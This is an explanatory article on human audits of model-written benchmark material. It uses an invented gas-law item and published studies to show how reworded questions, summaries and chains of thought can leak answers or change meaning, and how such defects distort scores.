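# Human checks of model-written questions, summaries and reasoning in benchmark pipelines

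## What can go wrong when a model rewrites a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure what language models can do and to compare them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some ability. In GSM8K, for example, the task is solving grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match on the final answer, and the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning. An item is one benchmark question with everything needed to score it. A multiple-choice item has a stem (the question without its answer options), a gold answer (the option the benchmark counts as correct) and distractors (the remaining options, which the item's writer means to be wrong).

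Language models now do much of the work of making benchmark items. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks and 31.2% included items generated by a language model. The review covers papers only up to 2024, so the share with model-generated items has probably grown since. Many projects combine the two practices by having a model turn an existing item into a new text. This step is a transformation, and the model that performs it is the rewriter. The rewriter has a different job from the model being tested, although one model can do both.

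### Why researchers transform items

One reason to rewrite a benchmark is the suspicion that models have memorised its questions. Developers train models on web text, where benchmark questions also circulate, and a model that has seen a question before may recall the answer without working it out. Writing new questions is expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPQA, a set of 448 science questions written by experts, at more than $120,000. Rewording old questions is cheap, and a model that knows only the old wording should do worse on the new. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports that accuracy fell on reworded questions from ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, and takes this as a sign of memorisation or of reliance on surface cues.

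Other researchers reword items to test robustness, since real users phrase the same request in many ways. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to write 264,761 paraphrases of questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested 34 models on them. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) had models rewrite items in the writing styles of different personas.

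A third use of rewriting is to shorten questions and see how much of the text a model can do without, since long inputs take more time and money to process. The LessWrong post *does summarization affect llm performance* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o summarised the question stems in GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and the answer options were left unchanged. The summaries averaged 49% of the original word count.

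Finally, some researchers study whether one model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, helps another model. In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) gave the reasoning of four "sender" models to seven "receivers" and recorded which answers changed.

Reworded questions, summaries and chains of thought are all intermediate outputs, meaning text that one step produces and a later step uses. A pipeline can chain several of these steps together. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2026), a model first removes the answer from a background passage, and a rewriter then uses that passage to make the question less ambiguous. Next, a judge model discards rewrites that have drifted from the original question or that reveal more of the answer. The tested model receives a question only after these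 steps, and the experimenter gets one score for the whole chain.

Faults accumulate when a model rewrites a benchmark in several steps. If each of three steps introduces faults into 5% of its outputs, independently of the other steps, about 14% of items will have picked up at least one fault by the time they reach the tested model (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14).

### Three defects in one small item

Take an invented item:

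> A sealed rigid container holds an ideal gas at 300 K and 1 atm. It is heated to 600 K. What is the pressure?
>
> Options: 0.5 atm, 1 atm, 2 atm, 4 atm. Gold answer: 2 atm.

"Sealed" means the amount of gas is fixed, and "rigid" means its volume is fixed, so the pressure of an ideal gas is proportional to its absolute temperature. The new pressure is 1 atm × 600/300 = 2 atm. Each distractor matches a mistake: inverting the temperature ratio gives 0.5 atm, letting the gas expand at constant pressure gives 1 atm, and doubling twice gives 4 atm.

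A defect is a fault in an intermediate output that makes it unfit for the benchmark's stated purpose. Suppose a benchmark tests whether reasoning about gases helps a weaker model solve a problem, and the reasoning it receives includes "the volume cannot change, so the pressure doubles". The weaker model then only has to double the starting pressure of 1 atm. This is answer leakage, meaning that a text reveals information about the gold answer that it was supposed to withhold. A search for the gold answer, "2 atm", would miss the leak because that string doesn't appear in the sentence. The same sentence might be harmless in a benchmark that only tests whether a model can follow a finished solution, since there would be no reason to withhold the conclusion. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction by separating receivers that extract an answer already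 present in the reasoning from receivers that use partial reasoning to continue on their own.

A rewriter might shorten the stem to "Sealed container, ideal gas, 300 K, 1 atm, heated to 600 K. Pressure?" This cuts it from 24 words to 13, close to the average cut on GPQA Diamond. Everything in the shortened stem is true to the original, but it omits the word "rigid". A cylinder with a sliding piston is also a sealed container, and the gas inside it would expand and stay at 1 atm. Since 1 atm is among the options, the question now has two defensible answers, but only one is marked correct.

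Changing one preposition can change a question's correct answer. If the rewriter turns "heated to 600 K" into "heated by 600 K", the gas ends at 900 K instead of 600 K, and the correct pressure becomes 3 atm, which is not an option. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) prompted its rewriter to keep the problem logically equivalent, but automatically accepted a paraphrase if its numbers matched the original's. That check would miss this error because the numbers in the question are unchanged.

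Published work contains faults similar to all three. Sun and colleagues show a rewording of the question "At what age can you vote?" in which the rewriter added background about civic life and the phrase "In the United States". The addition narrowed the question and made the original gold answer wrong. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) lists faults that teachers found in multiple-choice questions models had written for data science courses, including questions that hint at their own answers, ambiguous answers, and a set of options without the correct one. Those models were writing new questions, so the list doesn't show how often these faults occur in rewritten items.

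The gas example pairs each defect with a particular output only for illustration. A reworded stem can also leak the answer ("What is the pressure once it has doubled?"), and a chain of thought can misstate the question. One step can also hide an error made in another. Given the summary without "rigid", a model that writes the reasoning may assume a fixed volume and arrive at 2 atm, and someone who reads only the reasoning will not notice the error.

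### Which way each defect pushes the score

Leaks raise the tested model's score. They let the model correctly answer some items that it would have missed, and they change little on items that it could already answer.

Lost or changed information mostly lowers the score, though less regularly, and it can penalise models that read the question more accurately. Many models will still assume a rigid container when the word "rigid" is missing, because textbook problems so often involve one, and they will choose 2 atm. A model that allows for the piston and answers 1 atm is marked wrong. With "heated by 600 K", a model that does the physics correctly gets 3 atm and has to pick a different answer, while a model that misreads "by" as "to" is marked correct. The score can also rise, since a summary may happen to omit a detail that would have misled the model. Sun and colleagues note that an aggressive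 rewording can make a problem substantially easier as well as harder.

The GPQA Diamond experiment fits the downward pattern. With the shortened stems, o3-mini fell from 75% to 64%, while GPT-4o-mini, which started at 41%, barely changed. Omitting a necessary condition can lower a model's score only on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, and o3-mini had more of those. But the experimenter also considered memorisation, in which case the change of wording alone would lower the score. We can't tell from the two percentages which explanation is right.

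Faulty reasoning also lowers scores when it is passed to another model. When Aggarwal and colleagues had models plant an error in their own reasoning before passing it on, the receiving models changed about half of their previously correct answers on GSM8K. Some of this drop may have come from confusing text rather than the planted errors, because annotators found roughly a quarter of the corrupted texts incoherent.

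### Why the average does not show it

A benchmark score is an average over items, so gains and losses can cancel. If the tested model gains g items that it used to miss after a transformation and loses l items that it used to get right, its score on N items changes by (g − l)/N. For example, if eight leaks on GPQA Diamond each gain the model an item and eight altered questions each lose it one, the score does not change, even though sixteen items are defective.

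Sun and colleagues therefore compare results question by question. Their measure, fidelity, is one minus the share of items on which a model that has never trained on the benchmark gets a different result after the update, or 1 − (g + l)/N in the notation above. For the sixteen items, it is 0.92. Fidelity adds gains and losses together instead of letting them offset each other, as the average does.

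Paraphrasing a benchmark's questions can change many individual grades without changing overall accuracy. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) graded 13 models on original questions and on paraphrases of them, taking the majority result over the different wordings. One small model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not change, yet 23.12% of the questions received a different grade. The paper attributes such apparent stability to "offsetting errors".

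Even a question-by-question comparison doesn't show why a result changed. The item may be defective, or the model may be unstable on it. Faghih and colleagues filtered their paraphrases with two automatic checks, and human annotators judged about 1,250 pairs, so most of those changed grades probably reflect the model's sensitivity to wording. An item whose result stays the same may also be defective, as with the missing "rigid" that a model fills in by default.

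When the average does move, the problem is worse, because a defect can produce the same change that the experiment is looking for. Researchers testing for memorisation or robustness expect scores to fall after rewording, but scores also fall when the rewording changes what the questions mean. Leaks can likewise produce the rise expected in a test of whether reasoning helps. Lunardi and colleagues found that most models scored lower on paraphrased questions while the ranking of models hardly changed, and they concluded that the models cope poorly with new wording. They relied on the models' answers as evidence that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. For instance, average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase of each question. But accuracy would also stay the same if a steady share of the paraphrases in every position had changed the meaning. The conclusion may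 well be right, and they say that the paraphrases need further validation, including manual checks, which they left to future work.

### What a human audit is

To find out whether a text has a defect, somebody has to compare it with the original and with the purpose of the benchmark. In a human audit, people check a sample of the outputs against written rules and record which ones fail. The share that fail is an estimate of the defect rate, which is the share of all outputs in the batch that have a defect. The estimate becomes more precise as people read more outputs.

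What a human check catches depends largely on its rules. For *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), native speakers compared sentences with their paraphrases and marked whether the meaning was the same. They were instructed to ignore differences of style and word order, but to reject any paraphrase with a flipped negation, a changed number, a reversed comparison, a changed modality (such as "may" for "must"), or any other omission or addition that altered the claim. An auditor who applied these rules to the gas item would reject the stem without "rigid" as an omission, and "heated by 600 K" as a changed claim. The rules would not catch a leaked answer, because they cover only changes in meaning. A benchmark that must withhold the answer needs a separate rule against revealing it.

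An audit therefore checks only what its readers were told to judge. When two annotators and a model read 1,000 corrupted chains of thought for Aggarwal and colleagues, they judged whether each text was a recognisable attempt at the problem. This suited an experiment on misleading reasoning, but a high pass rate would have shown nothing about leakage. An audit of transformations also does not verify the original items, because even a perfect paraphrase preserves a gold answer that was already wrong.

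Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers verify the quality of all items, especially in large or automatically generated sets. Majurski and Matuszek used judge models throughout, citing earlier work in which people had validated that approach. They wrote that their findings would be stronger if human evaluation replaced one or more of the judges.

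## How does a chain of thought leak the answer?

A correct chain of thought nearly always ends by stating the answer. As with the gas item, this is leakage only when the benchmark is meant to measure some kind of help other than giving the answer.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, took the same view of explanations in general, and did not consider an explanation bad just because it leaked the answer. They estimated that human-written explanations gave the answer away about 85% of the time in a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time in a set where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, imagine a chain that consists only of the sentence "the answer is 5", which is short and never repeats itself, but which most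 people would not call reasoning.

An auditor therefore needs a rule for what the receiving model must still work out itself. For the gas item, the rule might let the text explain which gas law applies, but not state the new pressure or the factor by which the pressure changes.

### Four forms of leakage

| Form | Example from the gas item | What is left for the receiver to do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stated outright | "The new pressure is 2 atm." | Copy the figure |
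| Answer paraphrased | "The gas ends at twice its starting pressure." | Double 1 atm |
| Partial answer | "The pressure must rise, so 0.5 atm and 1 atm are out." | Choose between 2 atm and 4 atm |
| Reasoning written backwards | "We should arrive at 2 atm, a doubling. The temperature doubles too, which fits." | Copy the figure, or agree with the argument |

A paraphrase can give away an answer without using any of its words. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) constructed what they called vacuous rationales, which combine the question and the answer into one statement and add nothing. One of them reads "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach." The gold answer is "entailment", meaning that the first sentence implies the second, and the word "indicates" expresses that same relation.

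Partial answers are harder to judge because good reasoning also rules out options. In the gas item, striking out two of the four options raises the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to 50%. Whether that is too much help again depends on the written rule. When an answer has many parts, such as a logic puzzle's grid, a chain can reveal it one cell at a time.

Backward reasoning differs from the other forms because the writer already knew the answer and composed an argument that leads to it. An auditor often can't be sure of this from a single chain, but can find out from the prompt that produced it.

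### Copying an answer or continuing the reasoning

Cheng and colleagues designed an experiment that can distinguish copying from other kinds of help. Three "provider" models each wrote a chain of thought for every problem, and four weaker "receiver" models then tried the same problems given these chains. The problems came from three benchmarks: AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999; MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions on academic subjects; and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles solved by filling in a grid.

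With the complete chain, the receivers nearly matched the providers. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. Without help, the receivers solved 16% to 46% of the AIME problems, while the providers solved 70% to 84%. These scores alone might suggest that small models follow the reasoning of larger ones very well.

To find out where the help came from, the researchers cut each chain into ten segments of roughly equal length and showed the receiver the first segment, then the first two, and so on up to the whole chain. They tested each length in two ways, once closing the reasoning at the cut and making the receiver answer immediately, and once letting it continue the reasoning before it answered. They recorded the cut at which the receiver first answered correctly and the cut at which the chain first contained the complete correct answer.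 The percentages that follow cover only cases where the provider was right and the receiver was right at least once.

On AIME, 94.5% of the first correct forced answers came at or after the point where the answer appeared in the chain. The four receiver models also improved at almost the same rate, although their unaided scores were far apart. Copying would produce this pattern, since a weak model can copy a number as well as a strong one.

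When the receivers could continue reasoning, the AIME result reversed, and 88.1% of first correct answers came before the answer had appeared in the chain. Some of these were for problems the receivers could solve without help, so Cheng and colleagues looked separately at 494 cases in which a receiver had failed without any of the chain and succeeded before the answer appeared. A judge model found that the partial chain mainly contributed a way to approach the problem in 235 cases and concrete intermediate results in 234, while 25 were mixed or unclear. The labels are rough (the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked), but the chains clearly helped in ways other than giving the answer.

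The result was different on MMLU-Pro, where 64.4% of first correct forced answers came before the chain had stated the answer. The receivers already differed from one another before seeing any of the chain, so much of their success came from prior knowledge. Two features of the method probably also raise the figure. A receiver that guesses among ten options gets a new chance to be right at every cut. The judge model that looked for the answer was instructed to ignore partial narrowing, so a chain that had ruled out eight of the ten options still counted as not having revealed the answer.

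On ZebraLogic, 40.1% of first correct forced answers came before the complete solution had appeared. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because at the first correct forced answer the chain had already stated an average of 82.8% of the cells in the solution. Receivers that could continue reasoning needed only 37.7% of the cells.

### Why one remedy does not fit all three

If a researcher removed the answer and everything after it from every chain, receivers on AIME with forced answers would lose nearly everything they had been using. Their score would fall close to what they can manage by answering immediately, so it would be a poor measure of whether the reasoning helped. It would be better to cut the chain before the answer and let the receiver continue the reasoning. For the gas item, the researcher could supply "the volume is fixed, so the pressure is proportional to the absolute temperature"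 and leave the calculation to the receiver.

On MMLU-Pro, the same cut does not solve the main problem, because many of the receiver's correct answers never depended on the chain. The researcher also needs the receiver's score on the same questions with no chain, and only the gain over that baseline can count as help. Tests that let the receiver continue the reasoning need a baseline too, since the receiver may be solving the problem by itself.

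For ZebraLogic, a filter that looks for the complete solution would pass chains that contain four fifths of it. The filter has to count how many cells of the solution each chain reveals, and someone has to set the limit.

### Scoring again without the leaked answers

Researchers can also leave the chains as they are, find the leaks afterwards, and check whether the results hold without them. Roytburg and colleagues did this with 84,396 chains from 12 reasoning models. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA and the LSAT, the admissions test for American law schools. They scored each chain's usefulness by having two weak models continue it from many cut-off points and averaging the models' accuracy. A reasoning model that stated its answers early would score well even if its reasoning were hard to follow.

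Answers usually appeared late, with a median position between 87% and 89% of the way through the chain. But 15.6% of the correct chains on MATH stated the answer in the first half, as did 12.6% on GPQA and 10.2% on the LSAT. The researchers then dropped every partial chain in which their detector had found the answer and ranked the 12 models again. Across all three benchmarks combined, the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was 0.92 on the LSAT and 0.87 on MATH, but only 0.61 on GPQA.

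Most of the ranking, then, did not depend on leaked answers, but Kimi-K2-Thinking's position did. It fell from first to sixth place on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. The original ranking would have misled a reader who wanted to know whether that model's reasoning is useful to weaker models, and the high overall correlation would not have revealed the problem.

Roytburg and colleagues also ran a test that needs no leak detector. They gave the weak models chains that ended in a wrong answer. The reasoning models ranked similarly by how accurate the weak models were with their correct chains and with their wrong ones, with correlations of 0.78 on MATH, 0.81 on GPQA and 0.64 on the LSAT. If the weak models had merely copied, the reasoning models whose correct chains helped most should have done the most damage with their wrong ones. Accuracy was still about 33 points lower on the wrong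 chains, so what the weak models read did influence them.

A count of leaks is sometimes enough to show that they explain little of a gain. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write up to ten short hints on a mathematics problem for a larger model. On a set of hard problems, the hints raised the share that the larger model solved within 128 attempts from 19.0% to 39.2%. A check for leakage flagged 0.44% of the hints, and 3% of the problems had at least one flagged hint. Even if the larger model solved all of those problems only because of the leaks, that would explain about 3 points of the 20-point gain. This estimate doesn't cover leaks that the check couldn't recognise.

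Labiad and colleagues also tested each problem with hints written for a different one, and the success rate dropped to 23.9%. This control shows that the hints have to fit the problem, but it can't rule out leakage, because a leaked answer also fits only its own problem.

### When the writer already knows the answer

The models that wrote the chains in the provider and receiver experiment never saw the gold answer. Their chains still leaked answers because a capable model works out the answer and then states it. Some pipelines do show the model the gold answer, usually because this is an easy way to get chains that end with the correct answer.

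*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the two practices. The model Qwen3-8B wrote chains for the same 935 mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt contained only the problem, and the other added the gold answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers kept only chains that ended in the correct answer, so both sets would pass a check of the final answer.

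When the model could see the answer, it stated it within the first fifth of the chain in 47.4% of cases, compared with 26.6% when it was answer-blind. The median first mention came 30% of the way through the chain, compared with 59%. Trimming the end of each chain would therefore leave many leaks in place. Even cutting off the second half would leave the answer in more than half of the chains written with the answer in view, and in fewer than half of the others.

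Lee and colleagues set out to study training data. Qwen3-8B scored 95.1% on a 500-problem test from MATH when they trained it on chains it had written without seeing the answer, and 78.9% when they trained it on chains written towards a known answer. Most of the loss came from the instruction to reach the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but gave a neutral instruction, the trained model scored about 94%. When the prompt asked the writer to derive the result first and reveal it only at the end, the trained model scored 90.7%, and 36.0% of those chains still stated the answer in the first fifth. The researchers found no loss on multiple-choice tests from training on any of these chains.

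These accuracies measure what a model learns from such chains, not what a receiver can copy from them during a test. The figures on early answers apply more directly to copying because they describe the texts themselves. They are a good reason for benchmark makers to keep the gold answer from any model that writes reasoning, though this won't stop every leak.

### What a text search misses, and when it raises false alarms

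The simplest way to detect a leak is to search for the gold answer. For MATH, Roytburg and colleagues combined four search patterns: the answer in the box that conventionally marks a final result, the answer after "therefore", the answer after a phrase such as "the answer is", and the answer on its own. They tested the detector on 100 hand-labelled sentences. Of the sentences it flagged, 92% did commit to the answer, but it found only 74% of the sentences that did. By that estimate, some of their "answer-free" chains still contained the answer.

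In the gas item, a search for "2 atm" would miss "two atmospheres", "about 203 kPa" and "the third option". It would also miss a chain that rules out the other three options without stating the answer. A longer list of patterns helps with units and spellings but does little for eliminations, which can take any form.

A text search raises a false alarm when the gold answer appears in the chain for some reason other than a leak. A search for the bare number 2 would flag a chain that says "compare state 1 with state 2", and a search for "2 atm" would flag one that begins by listing the four options. Such false alarms are constant with multiple-choice items, and for MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic, Cheng and colleagues had a judge model look for the answer instead.

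For AIME they did use a search, counting the answer as revealed once the gold number appeared anywhere in the chain. A small number such as 25 can easily turn up in an unrelated calculation, which makes the leak seem to come earlier than it did. Such accidental matches inflate the 94.5% of forced answers that came at or after the leak and lower the 88.1% of continued answers that came before it, so the finding about continued reasoning is the safer of the two.

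A match rate needs a baseline, because a chain can match the reference solution without copying it. Lee and colleagues repeated their comparison on programming problems and searched the chains for word-for-word fragments of the reference solution. Such fragments appeared in 92.1% of the chains whose writer had seen the solution and 12.2% of the chains whose writer had not. The matches in the second group presumably occurred because short programs for the same task tend to look alike. For multiple-choice items, a benchmark maker can get a similar comparison by searching for the distractors as well. If "4 atm" turns up as often as "2 atm", the chains are probably just listing the options.

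### Earlier measures of leakage

Before researchers could ask a capable language model whether a text reveals the answer, they trained small models to detect this. Hase and colleagues used one as a "simulator" to predict another model's answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the simulator predicts the answer correctly from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking.

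For each item, the gain is 1 if the simulator is right with both texts and wrong with only the question, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) averages the gain separately in the two groups and then takes the midpoint:

> LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)
>
> LAS₀ = average gain over the items whose explanations do not leak
>
> LAS₁ = average gain over the items whose explanations leak

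In a hypothetical set of 100 explanations, 80 leak the answer. For those 80, the simulator gets 50 items right from the question alone and 78 with the explanation added, so LAS₁ = 28/80 = 0.35. For the other 20, it gets 10 right without the explanation and 11 with it, so LAS₀ = 1/20 = 0.05. The average gain over all 100 is 29/100 = 0.29, most of it from the leaking explanations. LAS weights the two groups equally despite their different sizes, so it is (0.35 + 0.05)/2 = 0.20.

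The measure depends on how well the simulator recognises a leak. When three of the researchers took over its role for 600 items, they found 428 leaks, 87 of which the simulator had missed. The definition also misses explanations such as "The pressure doubles" in the gas item, because a reader would need the starting pressure from the question to work out 2 atm. If every explanation in a set leaks, the group without leaks is empty and LAS is undefined.

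Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran into that last problem in *RORA* when they tested LAS on explanations with the answer added on purpose. In their own method, a small model first learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone, which reveals the words it relies on. A second model then rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. Finally, an evaluator trains on all the versions together, with a penalty for using whatever differs between them. The RORA score is how much the explanation then raises the evaluator's confidence in the correct answer.

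On a set of yes-or-no questions, explanations written by people scored 0.115, or 0.119 with the answer added, while the bare answer scored 0.038. When Jiang and colleagues left out the three stages, adding the answer raised the score from 0.121 to 0.673, the same score as the bare answer. RORA worked as intended, but it requires training new models for each dataset. In their 2026 studies, Cheng and colleagues and Roytburg and colleagues prompted a judge model wherever a text search was not enough.

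LAS is now mainly of historical interest, but one result from the same paper still matters for human checks. Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate explanations on a five-point scale. LAS did not predict the ratings, and the strongest predictor was whether the explanation gave the answer away. Leaking explanations scored slightly higher than non-leaking ones, averaging 2.58 against 2.44 for the common-sense questions and 3.21 against 3.02 for the sentence pairs. People who are asked only how good a piece of reasoning is will tend to prefer the version that ends "so the pressure is 2 atm", so an audit for leakage needs a separate question about whether the reasoning gives the answer away.

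## Is a reworded question clearer, or has it given the answer away?

Questions can leak their answers too, and these leaks are harder to recognise than those in a chain of thought. Scores rise when a question is made clearer, but also when it hints at its answer. Both explanations fit much of what Majurski and Matuszek found in their study of question rewriting.

Majurski and Matuszek's most striking result comes from a subset of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions. People and AI tools had already validated the subset. After a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, rewrote the questions, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 13.9% to 37.2%. Majurski and Matuszek attribute the gain to clearer questions.

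### From the original question to the rewritten one

Each question came with a background passage. For this subset, domain experts had found the passages by searching the internet after the questions were written. A model then removed the answer from each passage. It was given the question and the correct answer, and had to remove indirect clues too. For example, if a question asks for someone's year of birth, the passage must not mention the birthday. Majurski and Matuszek call the resulting passage answer-free context.

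The rewriter used this context to fill in background and spell out assumptions. The judge model checked for drift and also scored how much each question gave away its answer, on a scale from 1 to 10. A rewrite had to score no worse than the original. GPT-5-mini saw only the rewritten question, without the context.

### Evidence that the questions became clearer

The giveaway filter is one reason to believe that rewording clarified the questions, and a control experiment is another. Majurski and Matuszek put the answer-free context in front of the original question, so the tested model could read the same background for itself. Averaged over all models and datasets, models scored 13.5 percentage points higher on rewritten questions than on original questions with the context, and 13.0 points higher than on original questions alone. The context by itself therefore did not help on average, and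 may have lowered scores by about half a point. If it had still contained the answers, the tested models should have been able to find some of them.

The control is less reassuring for Humanity's Last Exam. On that subset and on other datasets that need more reasoning, rewritten questions had no consistent advantage over original questions with the context. The context itself seems to have helped, so the rewriter may have passed on facts that the tested model lacked, rather than clarifying the question or leaking the answer. The experts had chosen the passages because they bore on the answer, so even without the answer, the passages may have contained most of what a model needed to work it out.

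Fixing real faults in a benchmark can raise scores substantially. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all of Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 items unchanged and 1,143 after repairs, and left 689 as uncertain. The faults in the questions included ambiguous wording, false premises, missing conditions and garbled notation. On items with a faulty question or a wrong reference answer, eight models gained 30 to 40 points on average after the repairs.

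But some of that gain came from correcting wrong answers, and earlier checks should have removed most wrong answers from the subset Majurski and Matuszek started with. The experts making the repairs could also see the reference answers. None of the 19 fault categories that Zhai and colleagues used covers a question that gives its answer away, so their repairs could contain hints too.

### Did the rewriter see the answer?

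Majurski and Matuszek give two accounts of what information the rewriting model is given. In their methods section, it receives the correct answer. In their results section, it receives only the context, which doesn't include the answer, and they describe the tested model in the control as having "access to all information the rewriting model did". The two accounts can't both be right if they describe the same experiment.

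The rewriting prompt in the appendix matches the methods section. It lists the question, the correct answer and the context as the rewriter's input, and the template ends with a slot for each. This shows only that the template could include the answer. Majurski and Matuszek have published their code, so an auditor could check whether the rewriter received it.

The same prompt repeatedly forbids the rewriter to include the answer or anything that would give it away, but it also calls for all relevant context and a question "as long and detailed as required". A model that thoroughly follows the instruction to add context may well give the answer away. The rewriter also had to check that the supplied correct answer was the best version, then return its own version. If the experimenters scored against the returned version, the rewriter could have changed the gold answer along with the question.

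Whether the rewriter saw the answer also affects how to interpret the controls. When Majurski and Matuszek asked the tested model to rewrite the question and answer it in a single pass, using nearly the same prompt and the same context, the improvement disappeared. They conclude that rewriting and answering work better as separate steps. This is plausible if neither rewriter saw the answer. The single-pass model presumably did not see it, since that would have made the test pointless. If the separate rewriter did see it, leaking the answer into the reworded question would produce the same result.

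The giveaway score suits questions about facts, but it may not work for questions that already contain everything needed to answer them. In the judge's prompt, a rating of 1 means that the question lacks the information required to answer it, and 10 means that the information is present. A judge that followed this definition literally would give the original gas question a 10. No rewrite could then score worse, so the filter would pass even one that ended "so the pressure doubles". A judge model may apply the definition more sensibly in practice, but Majurski and Matuszek did not have people check its ratings.

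### The zinc sulfide example

One example in the paper is about zinc sulfide, whose crystals are used in lasers. The rewritten question replaces "what kind of lasers" with "which portion of the electromagnetic spectrum". The context shown with the example doesn't narrow the question in this way.

"What kind of lasers" has more than one correct answer. According to IPG Photonics' *Mid-IR Crystals*, a manufacturer's product page, zinc sulfide crystals with added chromium or iron suit lasers operating at infrared wavelengths of roughly 2 to 6 microns. "Mid-infrared lasers" would therefore be correct, but so would "solid-state lasers", because the material that amplifies the light is a solid. The paper doesn't print the gold answer. If it is "mid-infrared", a model that answered "solid-state" would have lost the point unfairly, and the rewritten question is better.

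To judge such a change, an auditor can ask which answers it removes:

| Change | Example | Answers it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Lasers of what type?" | None |
| Disambiguation | "Which portion of the spectrum?" | True answers that the question's author did not want, such as "solid-state" |
| Hint | "Which part of the infrared?" | False answers, such as "ultraviolet" |

The change in the paper makes the question clearer but also partly gives the answer away. It rules out "solid-state", which was true but probably unwanted. It also rules out "gas lasers" and "dye lasers", wrong answers that a model that knew nothing about zinc sulfide might have guessed. Since most lasers emit infrared, visible or ultraviolet light, such a model now has a short list to guess from.

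The rewriter may have taken the idea of the spectrum from the gold answer or from general knowledge of what these crystals are used for, and the example doesn't show which. The source matters for repairing the pipeline, but it doesn't change the effect on this item.

In the gas question, both 1 atm and 2 atm are defensible when the shortened stem omits "rigid". Restoring the word disambiguates the question because it rules out only 1 atm. Changing "What is the pressure?" to "What does the pressure rise to?" in the full question gives a hint, because it rules out 0.5 atm and 1 atm, which were already wrong. This change looks like an ordinary rewording, but it doubles the chance of a lucky guess.

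### What a human audit would have to look for

An auditor of Majurski and Matuszek's rewrites would need to compare each rewritten question with the original question, the context and the gold answer. For each added or altered phrase, the auditor would record which answers it rules out and whether its content comes from the original question, the context or neither. Content from neither needs the closest check, because it must have come from the gold answer or the rewriter's own knowledge.

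Facts that the rewording takes from the context must be judged differently. A fact that identifies what the question is about is usually harmless. A fact that the test-taker was expected to know makes the question easier without making it clearer, even if the fact is not close to the answer. The auditor would also have to confirm that the gold answer has not changed.

Such an audit could rule out leakage as the main cause of the gain. GPT-5-mini originally missed 86.1% of the questions, and it gained 23.3 points on the rewrites. If leaks explained the whole gain, and each one turned a wrong answer into a right one, about 27% of the missed questions must have leaked (23.3/86.1). If the audit found hints in only 2% or 3% of the rewrites, most of the gain would have come from clearer wording and added facts. Even hints in 30% of the rewrites would not prove that leakage caused the gain, because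 the model might have answered some of those questions correctly after a clarification that contained no hints.

### Answer-blind rewriting

The simplest precaution is to keep the gold answer from the rewriter. An experimenter could also rewrite the same questions twice, once with the answer in view and once without, as Lee and colleagues did with chains of thought. If GPT-5-mini's gain remained when the rewriter hadn't seen the answer, the gain could not be due to the rewriter copying the answer into the question. The context would also have to be free of the answer, because the model that edits the context sees the answer and may leave traces of it there.

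Answer-blind rewriting can resolve an ambiguity the wrong way, because the gold answer is often the best evidence of what an ambiguous question means. A rewriter that sees only "sealed container" might clarify it as "a sealed cylinder with a movable piston". The rewritten question is clear, but its correct answer is 1 atm, while the benchmark's gold answer is still 2 atm.

When a repair depends on the gold answer, experts can make it under stricter rules. In the study by Zhai and colleagues, two teams independently proposed corrections with notes on each change, and another group of experts chose or combined them, keeping edits to a minimum. The teams marked an item as beyond repair if fixing it would have changed what it tested.

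A rewriter that isn't shown the answer can still leak it if it can solve the question. Almost any current model can work out that the gas ends at 2 atm, and may then write "What does the pressure rise to?", so hiding the gold answer from it achieves very little. Hiding the answer helps more on questions the rewriter can't solve, which should include many in Humanity's Last Exam, although a good background passage will make some of those solvable. A rewriter that solves the question wrongly can also hint at its own wrong answer, which would lower the score.

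### Screening for hints

Researchers who test language models as forecasters have a similar problem, because they often ask about events that have already happened and the question writer knows the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes how researchers tried to hide the outcome by slightly altering news-based questions to create similar ones with the opposite outcome. The new questions were still so specific that nobody would have asked them before the event. An invented example is "Will the minister resign in March over a leaked email?", which doesn't state the outcome but lets a reader guess that something of the kind occurred.

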